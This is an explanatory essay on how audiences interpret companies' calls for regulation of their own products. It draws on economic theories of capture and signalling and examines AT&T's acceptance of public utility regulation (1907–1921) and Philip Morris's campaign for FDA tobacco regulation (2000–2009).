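# How audiences interpret companies' calls for regulation of their own products

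## What a company's call for regulation can tell its audience

Companies usually oppose government rules on what they sell, but occasionally one makes a call for regulation, a public request that government set binding rules for its own product or industry. Philip Morris did this when it backed federal control of tobacco in the 2000s, and AI companies have done it many times since 2023. The audience is anyone who hears the call and judges it, including the public, legislators, campaigners, rivals and the company's own employees. They cannot see the company's motives directly, and a firm worried about the harm its product does can issue the same statement as a firm that wants to burden its competitors.

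In September 2007, the New York Times article *In Turnaround, Industries Seek Regulations* reported that makers of toys, cars, antifreeze, fireworks, popcorn and cigarettes were asking Washington for federal mandates. Some of them had spent years blocking similar rules. Rick Melberth, who followed federal rules for the watchdog group OMB Watch, told the paper that he had never seen so many industries join a push for regulation. He did not yet know whether it would better protect the public or only the companies.

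### What counts as a call

The loosest form is support in principle, where a company favours some kind of rule without endorsing a specific text. ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax is an example. In May 2021 a Greenpeace activist secretly recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist. According to Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit, McCoy called the company's position a "great talking point" and said that nobody was going to propose such a tax. Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised and insisted that the remarks did not reflect the company's positions, as Axios reported in *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021). Whichever man was right, Exxon could hold its position indefinitely without paying any carbon tax.

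Support for a named bill gives listeners more to check than a general call for regulation does. When Microsoft backed a California bill against "algorithmic discrimination", or unfair treatment by automated decision systems, anyone could compare the bill's text with Microsoft's existing practices. *Please stop being surprised when businesses say 'Regulate me'*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, interpreted that support as another case of big business acting in its own interest.

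A company may also accept a rule that it once opposed. After California and Oregon required antifreeze to contain a bitter additive to stop children and pets from drinking it, the manufacturers' trade group dropped its opposition to a federal standard. It proposed one jointly with an animal welfare group, and the proposal included protection against liability claims over the new formula. A company may change its position in this way only because it expects some rule to come anyway.

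Calling for regulation is different from self-regulation, in which firms set voluntary limits for themselves. Nobody can fine a company for dropping these limits, and they do not bind competitors that never agreed to them. People confuse the two partly because a company can use either one to prevent a stricter law.

### What the company might want

A company may call for regulation out of real concern about harm, even if it also has self-interested motives. A producer often knows better than anyone how its product hurts people, but if it pays for safety measures that its competitors skip, it may lose sales to them. In 2006, contaminated spinach from a single 50-acre farm in California sickened nearly 200 people in 26 states and killed a woman in Wisconsin, and growers lost almost the whole national crop. Large growers, who had good reason to want their competitors' spinach to be safe as well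 as their own, then came out for mandatory safety standards.

Other firms want legal certainty. In 2018, brokerages were asking for clarity about a rule that would have required financial advisers to act in their clients' best interest. The rule was struck down that year, but the firms had already changed their products and fees to prepare for it, Axios noted in *Yes, some companies actually want to be regulated* (2018). Small firms can want certainty too. Amy Tucker ran a Seattle company whose toys already contained no lead or phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic), and she welcomed Washington State's ban on both. When other states began to write their own versions, she complained to the Los Angeles Times of "50 different sets of regulations" (*Too many rules to play by, toy makers say*).

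A national law that overrides state laws on the same matter (federal preemption) would solve Tucker's problem, the patchwork of state laws, but it can also shield manufacturers from lawsuits and tougher state rules. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, pointed out in the 2007 Times article that recent federal rules on drug labels and mattress fires had done both. "This is Christmas," he said of the industries concerned. A listener who wants to know whether a company seeks uniform rules or this protection can ask whether it would accept a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. A refusal proves little, because a minimum would not end the patchwork, but a company that accepts one gives up protection from tougher state rules.

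Forestalling means using a voluntary step or a mild rule to reduce demand for a stricter one. In 2007 manufacturers expected Democrats to gain power in Washington, and regulatory experts told the Times that this led some manufacturers to seek the least burdensome rules they could get. In interviews about responsible AI in companies, reported in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), one participant warned that private firms would face stricter requirements if they failed to act on their own, and companies hoped that good behaviour would earn them a say in regulation. Experiments described by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) suggest that the tactic can work on the public.

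Some companies call for regulation to repair their reputations. Bass and Melberth (2007), in *Regulatory Proposals from Industry Don't Address Underlying Problems*, listed tainted lettuce, lead paint on toys and disease-causing popcorn flavourings among the scandals after which industries proposed new rules in the hope of restoring consumer confidence.

The remaining explanation is that the company wants to raise rivals' costs by backing a rule that burdens competitors more than itself. Makers of all-terrain vehicles opposed mandatory standards for years, but came to support them as they lost market share to cheaper Chinese machines. Those machines did not meet the voluntary standard, and some had inadequate brakes.

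Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a dominant firm facing a fringe of small competitors can profit by raising their costs. Unlike predatory price cutting, which loses money at once that the firm may never recover, this strategy needs no initial sacrifice, because the rivals cut output immediately and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price at which it can sell its old output rises by more than its own average cost does. Suppose a safety rule adds $4 to the cost of each unit for the small firms and $1 for the dominant one, and the price rises by $3. The dominant firm then earns $2 more on every unit, even if it sells no more than before. Their own example was a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the point to technology, where large companies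 promote the standards they already follow as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply.

Two days after the Times article, a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market (2007) tried to find the companies' motive by elimination. It argued that voluntary standards could provide uniformity, consumer confidence and fewer lawsuits, as private certifiers do for kosher food. Companies could even ask for an optional government standard that protected whoever met it from liability. Since they were asking for mandates instead, they presumably wanted something that only a mandate could give. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a mandate also applies to an importer who ignores the voluntary standard and sells a vehicle with bad brakes. A company might want that for honest reasons, dishonest ones, or simply to stop losing sales.

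### Capture, and the bootleggers

The suspicion that industries write their own rules has a famous academic source in the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He named four benefits an industry may seek from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help with fixing prices. Cash is the least attractive if newcomers can claim a share. He used this to explain why American oil refiners preferred import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, to a direct subsidy.

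Stigler tested the idea on truck weights. By the early 1930s every state limited them, and the railroads, which were losing freight to trucks, had an interest in low limits. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the railroad. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was long, since trucks competed poorly with railroads over long distances. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation in limits between states.

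The test supports a slightly different claim from the famous sentence, because the truckers were the regulated industry and they did not acquire those limits. The railroads used the state against them. Stigler conceded that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurt the industry they fall on, though he thought them exceptional. A fiftieth-anniversary retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. The article is now the standard reference for regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on the article that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

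Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why an industry may want to keep regulations that impose costs on it. While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones. He named his explanation after the supporters of laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to back them. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported the laws because they shut legal competitors for the day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called this a "perhaps novel but crude theory". Cynics tend to miss that the bootlegger's support does not make the Baptist wrong about the rule. A company that calls for regulation of its own product often plays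 both roles, giving public-spirited reasons while standing to profit from the rule.

*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) offers the broadest evidence on how common it is for large firms to seek rules that hurt smaller competitors. In its model, a rule can raise a firm's fixed costs, which it pays once however much it sells, or its cost per unit. A $1 million testing laboratory adds ten cents a unit for a firm that sells ten million units but $10 a unit for one that sells a hundred thousand, so some small firms leave the market and the large ones pick up their customers. Large firms in the model therefore lobby for rules that raise fixed costs, while no firm lobbies for rules that raise only unit costs.

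To see whether real firms behave this way, Macedoni and Weinberger classified more than 3,000 American lobbying reports by hand, then used these to guide a machine learning tool that sorted over 30,000 reports into support for or opposition to stricter rules. Larger firms were more often in support, most clearly in concentrated industries and in those where regulation was already expensive. Firms with heavy debts or a lot of fixed capital were more often opposed. This is good evidence that size predicts position, and the pattern is consistent with firms supporting regulation to raise their rivals' costs. But it doesn't establish any single company's motives, and it depends on what lobbyists chose to write down. ExxonMobil, for instance, is classified as a supporter of stricter rules in every case where Macedoni and Weinberger could determine its position.

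### Three beliefs that a call can change

A company's call for regulation may change an audience's opinion of the company, the product, or the proposed rule. People who argue about whether a call "worked" often confuse these separate effects.

Trust in a company is the belief that it would protect the public even when doing so hurt its own interests. A distrusted company can still strengthen the belief that its product is dangerous, since firms don't lightly advertise the hazards of what they sell. Support for the rule depends on both beliefs and on much else. The campaigners in the 2007 Times article show that these opinions don't always go together. Sarah Klein of the Center for Science in the Public Interest wanted the same food safety rules as the grocery stores, called it "a strange-bedfellow situation", and continued to support the rules. Edmund Mierzwinski of the U.S. Public Interest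 Research Group said of industry's proposals in general, "I don't trust them."

A company's call for regulation can make people more likely to believe its product is dangerous and less likely to trust the company. A listener may reason that the product must be risky if even its manufacturer wants a law, and that the manufacturer has probably drafted a law to suit itself. This is a problem for a company that hoped to restore confidence in its product.

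### Talk and cost

A call for regulation begins as what economists call "cheap talk", a statement that requires nothing further of the speaker, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. Cheap talk can still inform listeners. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something and a listener who must act on what the speaker says. In this model, the speaker reveals at best a rough category, never the exact truth, but the categories can be finer when the two want more similar things.

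Suppose a product's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Legislators want the strictness of the rule to equal the danger. The company knows the danger and wants the rule 10 points stricter than that, because strict rules hurt its rivals. If legislators believed exact figures, the company would always add 10, so they would stop believing them. They can still believe vaguer messages. If the company says "minor" when the danger is below 30 and "serious" when it is above, legislators set the rule at the average of each range, 15 or 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the company wants a rule of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to shift the boundary. Legislators therefore learn only roughly how dangerous the product is. If the company wants the rule at least 25 points stricter than the danger, it will say "serious" whatever the danger, and legislators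 learn nothing.

To do better, a speaker needs a costly signal, an act that informs an audience because an insincere actor would find it too expensive. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gave the classic account, using job applicants rather than companies. Less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. A year of education costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker one half. If employers pay 2 to anyone with enough years and 1 to everyone else, any threshold between one and two years sorts the workers perfectly, because the extra pay exceeds the cost of studying only for the able worker. Education sorts them even if it teaches nothing, as long as it costs the less able more.

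An audience can learn something about a company's motives from the cost of a regulation it supports only if a self-serving company would have refused that cost. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), on corporate environmental claims, classes endorsing a voluntary framework or publishing a net-zero pledge as cheap, and refitting an industrial process as costly. For calls for regulation, though, the size of the cost is a poor guide, because a rule may cost a company $100 million a year and still benefit it by costing its competitors more. Similarly, the common intuition that we should believe people who argue against interest (take a position that appears to harm them), which psychologists have tested in the laboratory, applies here only if the harm is real.

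In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can convince other governments that they mean their threats. They can sink costs by spending money they can't recover whatever happens next, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that brings punishment at home only if they back down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He added that real governments don't always fit the model's logic.

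A company sinks costs when it rebuilds its product to meet the standard it is asking for before any law requires it. It ties its hands when it promises to support a specific bill in front of legislators, employees and reporters who would notice a retreat and penalize the company for it. Both signals can fail. A firm that has already paid for compliance has a new reason to want its rivals to pay too, so the sunk cost may show only that it is ready for the rule. A public promise doesn't bind the company if the audience isn't watching, which is usually the case once a bill goes into committee. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States might reassure other countries, adds that such a promise is more credible from a speaker with a reputation for restraint, and that ordinary embarrassment is too small a penalty when the gain from breaking the promise is enormous.

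A company that makes a modest sacrifice to support its call for regulation may be no more believable than one that only issues a press release. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two types of costly signal to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands: instalment costs, which the signaller commits to incur over time, and reducible costs, which it incurs now and can recover by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones for sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. Reducible costs, however, increased credibility even when they were low. The experiments concerned threats between states, so applying the results to companies is a guess.

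### The arithmetic of trust

Suppose an audience gives a 30% chance that a company is public-spirited and a 70% chance that it is self-serving. Suppose also that a public-spirited company in its position would call for regulation 80% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, implies that how far the call should change the audience's estimate depends on how often a self-serving company would do the same.

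Suppose 30 of every 100 companies are public-spirited and 80% of those call for regulation, while 60% of the self-serving ones do. The audience then hears 24 sincere calls and 42 insincere ones, so a call raises its confidence that the company is public-spirited from 30% to 36%. If only 10% of self-serving companies made the call, there would be 7 insincere calls and confidence would rise to 77%. If 90% did, there would be 63 insincere calls and confidence would fall to 28%.

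| How often a self-serving company calls for rules | Trust after a call | Trust if the company stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 28% | 46% |

A call for regulation raises trust only if a public-spirited company is more likely to make it than a self-serving one. Suppose a public-spirited company would make the call 80% of the time. If a self-serving company would also make it 80% of the time, the audience learns nothing about the company's motives from the call. If a self-serving company would make it more often than that, a company that stays quiet looks more public-spirited than one that makes the call.

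Much of the disagreement over particular calls is about the left-hand column, the chance that a self-serving company would make the call. People who think mainly of bootleggers and rivals' costs will put that chance near 90%, and will treat a warm statement about responsibility as mild evidence against the company. Support for a clause that would plainly hurt the company more than its rivals lowers the figure towards 10%. Vague support in principle doesn't lower it, because a self-serving company gives up nothing by offering it.

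By the same method, a call for rules can lower trust in a company while raising belief that its product is dangerous. Suppose the audience also thinks there is a 50% chance that the product is dangerous, whatever the company's character. If the product is dangerous, both kinds of company always call for rules, the public-spirited one out of conscience and the self-serving one for fear of lawsuits. If it is safe, the public-spirited company calls for rules 60% of the time and the self-serving one, hoping to hinder its rivals, 80%. Overall, they call for rules 80% and 90% of the time respectively, as in the table's last row. A call therefore lowers trust from 30% to 28% and raises the probability that the product is dangerous from 50% to 57%. It gives the audience more reason to want a rule but slightly less reason to let this company write it.

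## AT&T asks for public utility regulation, 1907–1921

After 1907 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), parent of the Bell telephone companies, offered to let governments control its prices if it could run the country's telephones as a single system. Its president, Theodore Vail, stated both terms in print.

### A monopoly under attack

After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies began to offer telephone service. Annual growth in the number of telephones rose from about 6% to 20%, according to Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*. By 1902 more than half of American towns with over five thousand people had competing systems. AT&T tried to outbuild the newcomers, and its prices, profits and share price fell. By 1907 it had about half of the market. *The Wires Go to War* puts its share below 50% but cites a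 census figure of 51.2%. Bankers from the Morgan group took control that year and brought back Vail, a former president of the company.

The independent telephone companies presented themselves as the public's rescuers. A writer in *Sound Waves*, an independent-movement magazine, called any company that would not provide telephones at reasonable cost "an enemy of the people" and asked why the Bell monopoly had escaped the trust investigations of the day. The magazine is poor evidence of subscribers' opinions, but it shows how AT&T's competitors hoped the public would see the company.

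Government ownership was a greater threat to AT&T than public criticism. The Canadian province of Manitoba took over its telephones in 1907, and Britain did so in 1911. By 1913 the United States was the only major country with a privately owned telephone system. Many American conservatives also supported public ownership. In 1912 Postmaster General Frank Hitchcock urged a federal takeover of the telegraph, against the wishes of President William Howard Taft.

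### What Vail offered

In the annual report for 1907, Vail wrote that there was no serious objection to public control if it was "independent, intelligent, considerate, thorough and just" and allowed investors a fair return. But he warned that some existing attempts to regulate rates would be ruinous if legislators persisted in them.

In the company's annual report for 1910, AT&T president Theodore Vail accepted permanent state commissions but wanted them to act like courts and stay out of management. He wrote that if the state was going to control telephone companies, "there should also be state protection" from rivals who served only the profitable customers. He also told shareholders openly how regulation would help AT&T. The public was tired of rival telephone systems, he said, and as people gained confidence in their protection against monopoly, "opposition against mergers will decrease."

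Vail argued for a single system on the grounds that a telephone is for reaching people. He imagined a town with two exchanges of 2,000 subscribers each and three men who belonged to both. The three paid twice to reach everybody, while the other subscribers could call only the people on their own exchange. Two flour merchants compete because a customer can buy from either, but the two exchanges sold access to different people, so neither could replace the other.

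AT&T's prices for 1909 partly supported this argument. In cities with two systems, the cheapest household service averaged $22.80 a year from Bell and $23.25 from its rivals, so a family that needed both paid about $46. In cities where Bell had no rival, a family paid $23.75 and reached everyone with a telephone. But $46 was less than the $56 that Bell had charged for one household telephone in 1894, before competition took hold. Vail replied that rates had fallen just as fast in cities without competition. That doesn't show that competition had no effect, because a Bell company without a rival might have cut its rates to keep one away.

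His argument also shows only that telephones should connect with one another, which AT&T could have arranged without owning them. Carl Jackson, the chairman of Wisconsin's regulatory commission, told Congress in 1919 that his state had about a thousand independent operators and no wasteful duplication. Wisconsin required companies to connect with each other and banned them from building rival lines. Larger systems did not cost less per telephone, either. AT&T's own vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, testified in the same hearings that costs per telephone rose as a city's system grew, because each operator could reach only about 10,000 lines and new switching stations needed expensive links between them.

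### Selling the single system

In 1908 AT&T began a national advertising campaign, 110 years before a later AT&T bought advertisements asking for internet rules. The 1908 slogan was "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". By universal service Vail meant that any subscriber should be able to reach any other through one system. Janson and Yoo repeat a description of the campaign as the first major corporate public relations campaign in history, and they note that it heavily stressed the cost and nuisance of keeping two telephones. Many readers knew that nuisance from home or the office, but few had any experience of a regulated monopoly, so they had to trust AT&T about that part of its offer.

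Newspapers also carried Vail's message. *Is Here to Stay* and *For Public Control* are articles with the same opening text under different headlines. Both praise his view that regulation "ought to have come" and report that nobody in financial circles had expected such frankness. The identical wording suggests that a syndicate or AT&T supplied the copy, so the articles are weak evidence that anyone was surprised. Vail had been accepting public control in print since early 1908.

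Modern opinion polls began only in the 1930s, so no one can say whether the campaign changed ordinary subscribers' minds. Letters, hearings, trade magazines and editorials show how officials, rivals and editors responded. Janson and Yoo find that the popular press largely opposed government ownership, as AT&T did. But editors who distrusted government management and political patronage may have opposed it without AT&T's persuasion.

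### State commissions and the 1910 act

By 1919, state commissions were setting telephone rates in forty-five states. AT&T gave up the freedom to set its own prices but gained a more predictable regulator. City councils had controlled many rates through the franchises that let companies put up lines, and independent companies had often won those franchises by promising low prices. When their costs rose, they had to ask the same councils for increases. A commission that promised every company a fair return could therefore appeal to independents as well as to AT&T, while city governments lost a way to discipline both.

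Although AT&T supported regulation by commission, its local company in Oklahoma took the state commission to court over a ruling against it and won. The judges held that the company could earn a return on what it had spent building up the business as well as on its physical equipment.

In 1910 Congress put telephone companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, and required just and reasonable rates. *Monopolization In Telecom And Media Markets*, in the Telecom Antitrust Handbook, explains that the law covered only long-distance service and did not address the structure of the industry, so AT&T kept buying competitors. AT&T gave up very little, since 98% of calls from cities in 1900 went to places within fifty miles.

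### The Kingsbury Commitment, 1913

Independent telephone companies complained to the Justice Department as AT&T bought neighbouring companies. Edward Murray, the president of a small company, wrote that AT&T meant to "buy or crowd out" the remaining independents. In August 1912 Attorney General George Wickersham asked AT&T to put off pending purchases until after the presidential election, and it did. He later passed the complaints to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which eventually dropped its inquiry.

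The pressure on AT&T grew after Woodrow Wilson took office in March 1913. The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit. In October the New York Times reported that the administration was preparing to take over the telegraph and telephone lines, and on 1 December the new Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, wrote that every argument for government ownership of the telegraph applied equally to the telephone.

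On 19 December Kingsbury settled the case with a letter to the Attorney General. According to FCC (2013), a centenary text from the federal communications regulator, AT&T promised to sell its stock in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company; to stop acquiring independent telephone companies; and to connect independents to its long-distance lines. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* describes a weaker second promise, that AT&T would stop buying a competitor whenever the ICC objected.

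Giving up its roughly 30% stake in Western Union was a real loss for AT&T. In exchange, it kept every telephone company it had already bought and escaped the kind of breakup the courts had imposed on Standard Oil two years earlier. Its promise to connect independents applied only to long-distance lines, so it did not help households that kept two telephones because their town had two local exchanges, the problem AT&T had complained about in its advertisements.

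In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, a note to his Attorney General the same day, Wilson called it "very gratifying that the company should thus volunteer" to adjust to competition. AT&T had volunteered while an antitrust suit was pending. The independents also hailed the letter at the time, according to the FCC text. The financier George Perkins objected in *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (1913) that the government was breaking up a partnership between telephone and telegraph that had brought the public cheaper and better service.

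The letter may also have forestalled government ownership. Janson and Yoo conclude that it diverted Wilson's interest from the idea. However, Wilson had already written that regulation was usually better than ownership, and the administration was divided, so he might have dropped the idea anyway.

Officials later weakened AT&T's promise, made in the Kingsbury Commitment, to stop buying competitors. According to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*, the Attorney General decided in 1914 that rival exchanges could merge into a single local system, even a Bell one. From 1917 AT&T could buy competitors if it sold as many telephones to other independents. Many historians therefore consider the Commitment ineffective. Janson and Yoo argue that it slowed mergers more than critics allow, and that Postmaster General Burleson did more than AT&T president Vail to restore the monopoly.

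### The government takes the wires

In July 1918 the House of Representatives voted 222 to 4 to let the president take over the telephone and telegraph systems. The vote is weak evidence that ten years of AT&T's advertising had failed, because the bill applied only in wartime, and one of its critics conceded that no member would refuse the president a power he said he needed to win the war. A bill for permanent government ownership had died in committee that year.

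The government ran the system for a year from 1 August 1918, with Burleson in charge. Kingsbury later denied that AT&T had supported the takeover. When Burleson summoned Vail to discuss compensation, Vail answered, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." Burleson told Vail's biographer that he had expected an autocrat interested in profits and found "a great, unselfish patriot". His change of mind was more complete than most in this history, but the evidence for it was thin, because he already had the power to fix the terms and Vail gave up nothing by inviting him to use it.

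The government gave AT&T generous terms, guaranteeing its dividend of eight dollars a share and taking on the risks of running the system. Burleson raised long-distance rates by 20%, approved higher local rates and let companies charge for installing telephones, as AT&T had long wanted. State regulators won injunctions against some of the increases, but the Supreme Court overturned the injunctions. Burleson also ordered companies to go ahead with plans to merge competing systems, and approved 34 such mergers. AT&T had given up formal control but gained higher prices, and a public official took the blame for them.

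By the summer of 1919 almost every organised audience wanted the wires returned to private control. State regulators had lost their power over rates, unions had found the government a worse employer to bargain with, and the independents wanted their businesses back. The congressman who had sponsored the takeover said he owed his constituents an apology if government control meant higher rates. Janson and Yoo describe the episode as the death knell for government ownership of American telecommunications. The failure of government control probably did more for Vail's position than his advertisements had.

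### The Willis-Graham Act, 1921

As his control of the telephone system ended, Burleson asked Congress to let telephone companies merge with the ICC's approval. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 largely granted this. AT&T accepted federal review of each purchase of a competitor, and in return it could resume buying them without fear of the antitrust laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the ICC approved 271 of 274 proposed acquisitions between 1921 and 1934. The commission may have been lax, or AT&T may have proposed only purchases it expected to be approved.

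The independents were no longer united. Some owners now wanted to sell, according to *History of Computer Communications*, and AT&T was an obvious buyer. A law that threatened one independent's future could raise the price another owner got for his company. Bell's share of the country's telephones reached 80% by 1934.

### Capture or bargain?

Free-market writers describe this as regulatory capture. Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* argues that AT&T had the most to gain from barriers to new competitors. Mises Wire, published by a libertarian institute, distinguishes entrepreneurs who win customers from those who win government favours. It puts Vail in the second group and quotes his statement that competition and regulation "are inconsistent with each other".

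Historians of AT&T have paid more attention to what the company feared and what its audiences wanted. Roland Marchand's *Creating the Corporate Soul* (1998) treats the advertising as political from the start, meant to protect a disliked company from public ownership and hostile regulation. Richard John's *Network Nation* (2010) also stresses political pressure, including from city governments, and argues that the failure of federal control made private ownership look legitimate. Robert MacDougall's *The People's Network* (2014) gives the independents and their local supporters a larger role and presents Bell's victory as the outcome of a political fight it could have lost.

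Milton Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997) is the hardest to reconcile with the capture story. Mueller argued that competition between unconnected systems had spread the telephone quickly, but that regulators and many users still came to prefer a single system. If so, Vail didn't have to deceive them. The clearest example is Burleson, who owned no telephone company and wanted to put the industry under the Post Office, yet agreed with Vail that one system should replace many. In Yandle's terms, he was the Baptist whose public-spirited reasons helped AT&T, the bootlegger.

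The two readings fit different years. Until 1913 AT&T was bargaining under threat. It dropped its long-standing opposition to oversight only after losing half the market, and made its largest concession with a lawsuit pending and a government takeover under discussion. After the wartime experiment discredited government ownership, AT&T had less to fear, and the 1921 rules suited it much better than those of 1913.

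Vail's call for regulation was always weak evidence of public spirit, because even a self-serving monopolist would gladly accept price limits in exchange for protection from rivals. It was better evidence that he expected some form of public control whatever AT&T did.

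## Philip Morris and tobacco regulation by the FDA, 2000–2009

AT&T's president explained in print how regulation would help his company. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette manufacturer, was less open when it began to call for federal regulation of tobacco in 2000. But a 1998 settlement between the industry and 46 states gave outsiders access to the company's internal papers, so they can compare what it told the public with what it told its directors.

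Most of the people who have made this comparison are tobacco-control researchers, who want less smoking and expect little good from the industry. The main study, McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), came from the University of California, San Francisco. The National Cancer Institute and the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity, funded it, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). The study quotes the company's own documents, but the researchers selected them and made the predictions. They found about 3,000 relevant documents, most of them from 2000 and 2001. At the time, the archive held none from 2004, the year the company announced its most important bargain with health groups.

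### From lawsuit to support

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine and issued rules to limit advertising that reached children. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never meant to give the FDA this power.

By then Philip Morris had begun to change its position. In October 1998 a company lawyer, Mark Berlind, wrote a 23-page memo arguing for federal regulation, according to Roll Call's *How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot* (2004). Berlind compared cigarettes with guns, alcohol and gambling, which the government regulates while largely leaving adults to judge the risks. Earlier that year the Senate had considered a bill that would have let the FDA take any step it thought necessary to protect the public from tobacco. The bill failed,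 but the company had seen how much worse a law could be.

In late February 2000, with the court case undecided, Philip Morris said that it wanted to discuss federal regulation even if it won. According to California Healthline's *BIG TOBACCO I*, it would accept more disclosure of harmful ingredients and stiffer measures against underage smoking, but not a cut in nicotine so deep that it amounted to prohibition. The company may only have been hedging against defeat, but it kept offering concessions after it won, which is better evidence that it wanted a law. It still faced the threat of legislation, however, because members of Congress introduced at least eight tobacco bills in 2000 and 2001.

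### What the "core principles" ruled out

A confidential Philip Morris document from 2000 offered support for FDA regulation based on "five core principles". PR Watch, an advocacy site hostile to the industry, quotes it at length in *Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?* The FDA would have to respect adults' right to take the risks of smoking, so it could not ban cigarettes or make them unpalatable. It would check that additives did not make smoking more dangerous, certify "reduced risk" products, and keep smokers informed as the science advanced. The company's lawyers drafted two versions of the fifth principle, on young people, one barring the FDA from regulating marketing to adults and the other barring it from regulating any marketing.

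Philip Morris had an understandable reason for wanting a new law instead of the one the FDA already enforced. The existing law required the agency to ban any drug or medical device that was not safe and effective, and no cigarette could pass that test. Berlind warned that using this law could lead to a "new Prohibition", in a passage quoted by Anne Landman, who writes about industry documents.

Other demands would have weakened the FDA in less obvious ways. In June 2001 four health groups objected to the rule on palatability. They pointed out that if the FDA ordered a change in ingredients and smoking fell slightly, companies could cite the fall as proof that the FDA had made cigarettes unpalatable and so exceeded its powers.

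Philip Morris also wanted the FDA to judge reduced-risk cigarettes by their benefit to the individual smoker, without counting their effect on how many people smoked. If a new cigarette cut each smoker's risk by 10%, but 20% more people smoked because they thought it was safe, total harm would be 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08 times what it was before. The FDA would have approved this cigarette under the company's standard but rejected it under a public health standard.

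The white paper that Philip Morris published in March 2001 left out one of the company's main requirements, that an FDA bill leave federal preemption of state warning labels in place. A 1965 law stopped states from requiring their own labels, and courts had interpreted this preemption as blocking some kinds of lawsuit against the industry. In early 2000, the staff of Senator Bill Frist, a Tennessee Republican, were drafting an FDA bill that would have repealed the preemption clause. John Scruggs, the company's chief lobbyist, told them that Philip Morris would do everything it could to kill any such bill. Someone who read only the white paper would not have known that the company cared about the clause.

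### Its public and private reasons

In the early 1990s Philip Morris's own pollsters found that Americans rated the company no higher than 34 on a scale from 0 to 100. McDaniel and Malone concluded that this image was hurting its share price, its political influence and the morale of its employees. In March 2001 Steven Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, told the board that regulation was part of a larger plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate company again. The company also thought some regulation was inevitable, and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would pass a milder law than a later Democratic Congress would.

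Philip Morris ran 12 focus groups to choose its public explanation for supporting FDA regulation. Participants found business reasons, such as predictable rules and fewer lawsuits, more plausible than moral ones. In an internal memo, the company then settled on stability, predictability and uniformity as core messages, along with the need to ensure that only informed adults chose to smoke. Philip Morris admitted to some self-interest because its audience would have assumed it anyway. The admission carried little risk because it covered only the respectable part of that interest.

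A national poll for Philip Morris in March 2001 found that 50% of adults viewed the company unfavourably. The figure fell to 35% once they were told that it supported FDA regulation. This is the most direct measurement in this case of how a call for regulation affects a company's reputation, but it probably overstates the effect. People who learn one favourable fact from a pollster have not heard critics respond to it, and most of the public would never hear the fact.

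The company designed some of its other polls to show to politicians. Its pollsters first offered registered voters two extremes, and 53% agreed that the tobacco industry needed no further regulation, while 41% agreed that the government should regulate it nearly out of existence. The pollsters then described a compromise in which the FDA would help prevent youth smoking, inform smokers about ingredients and set criteria for marketing reduced-risk cigarettes, and 70% found it acceptable. The company's public relations firm told lobbyists to mention such figures in private talks with Democrats. But the health groups' proposal, which would have given the FDA strong powers over an industry that continued to exist, also fell between the two extremes, and respondents might have accepted it too.

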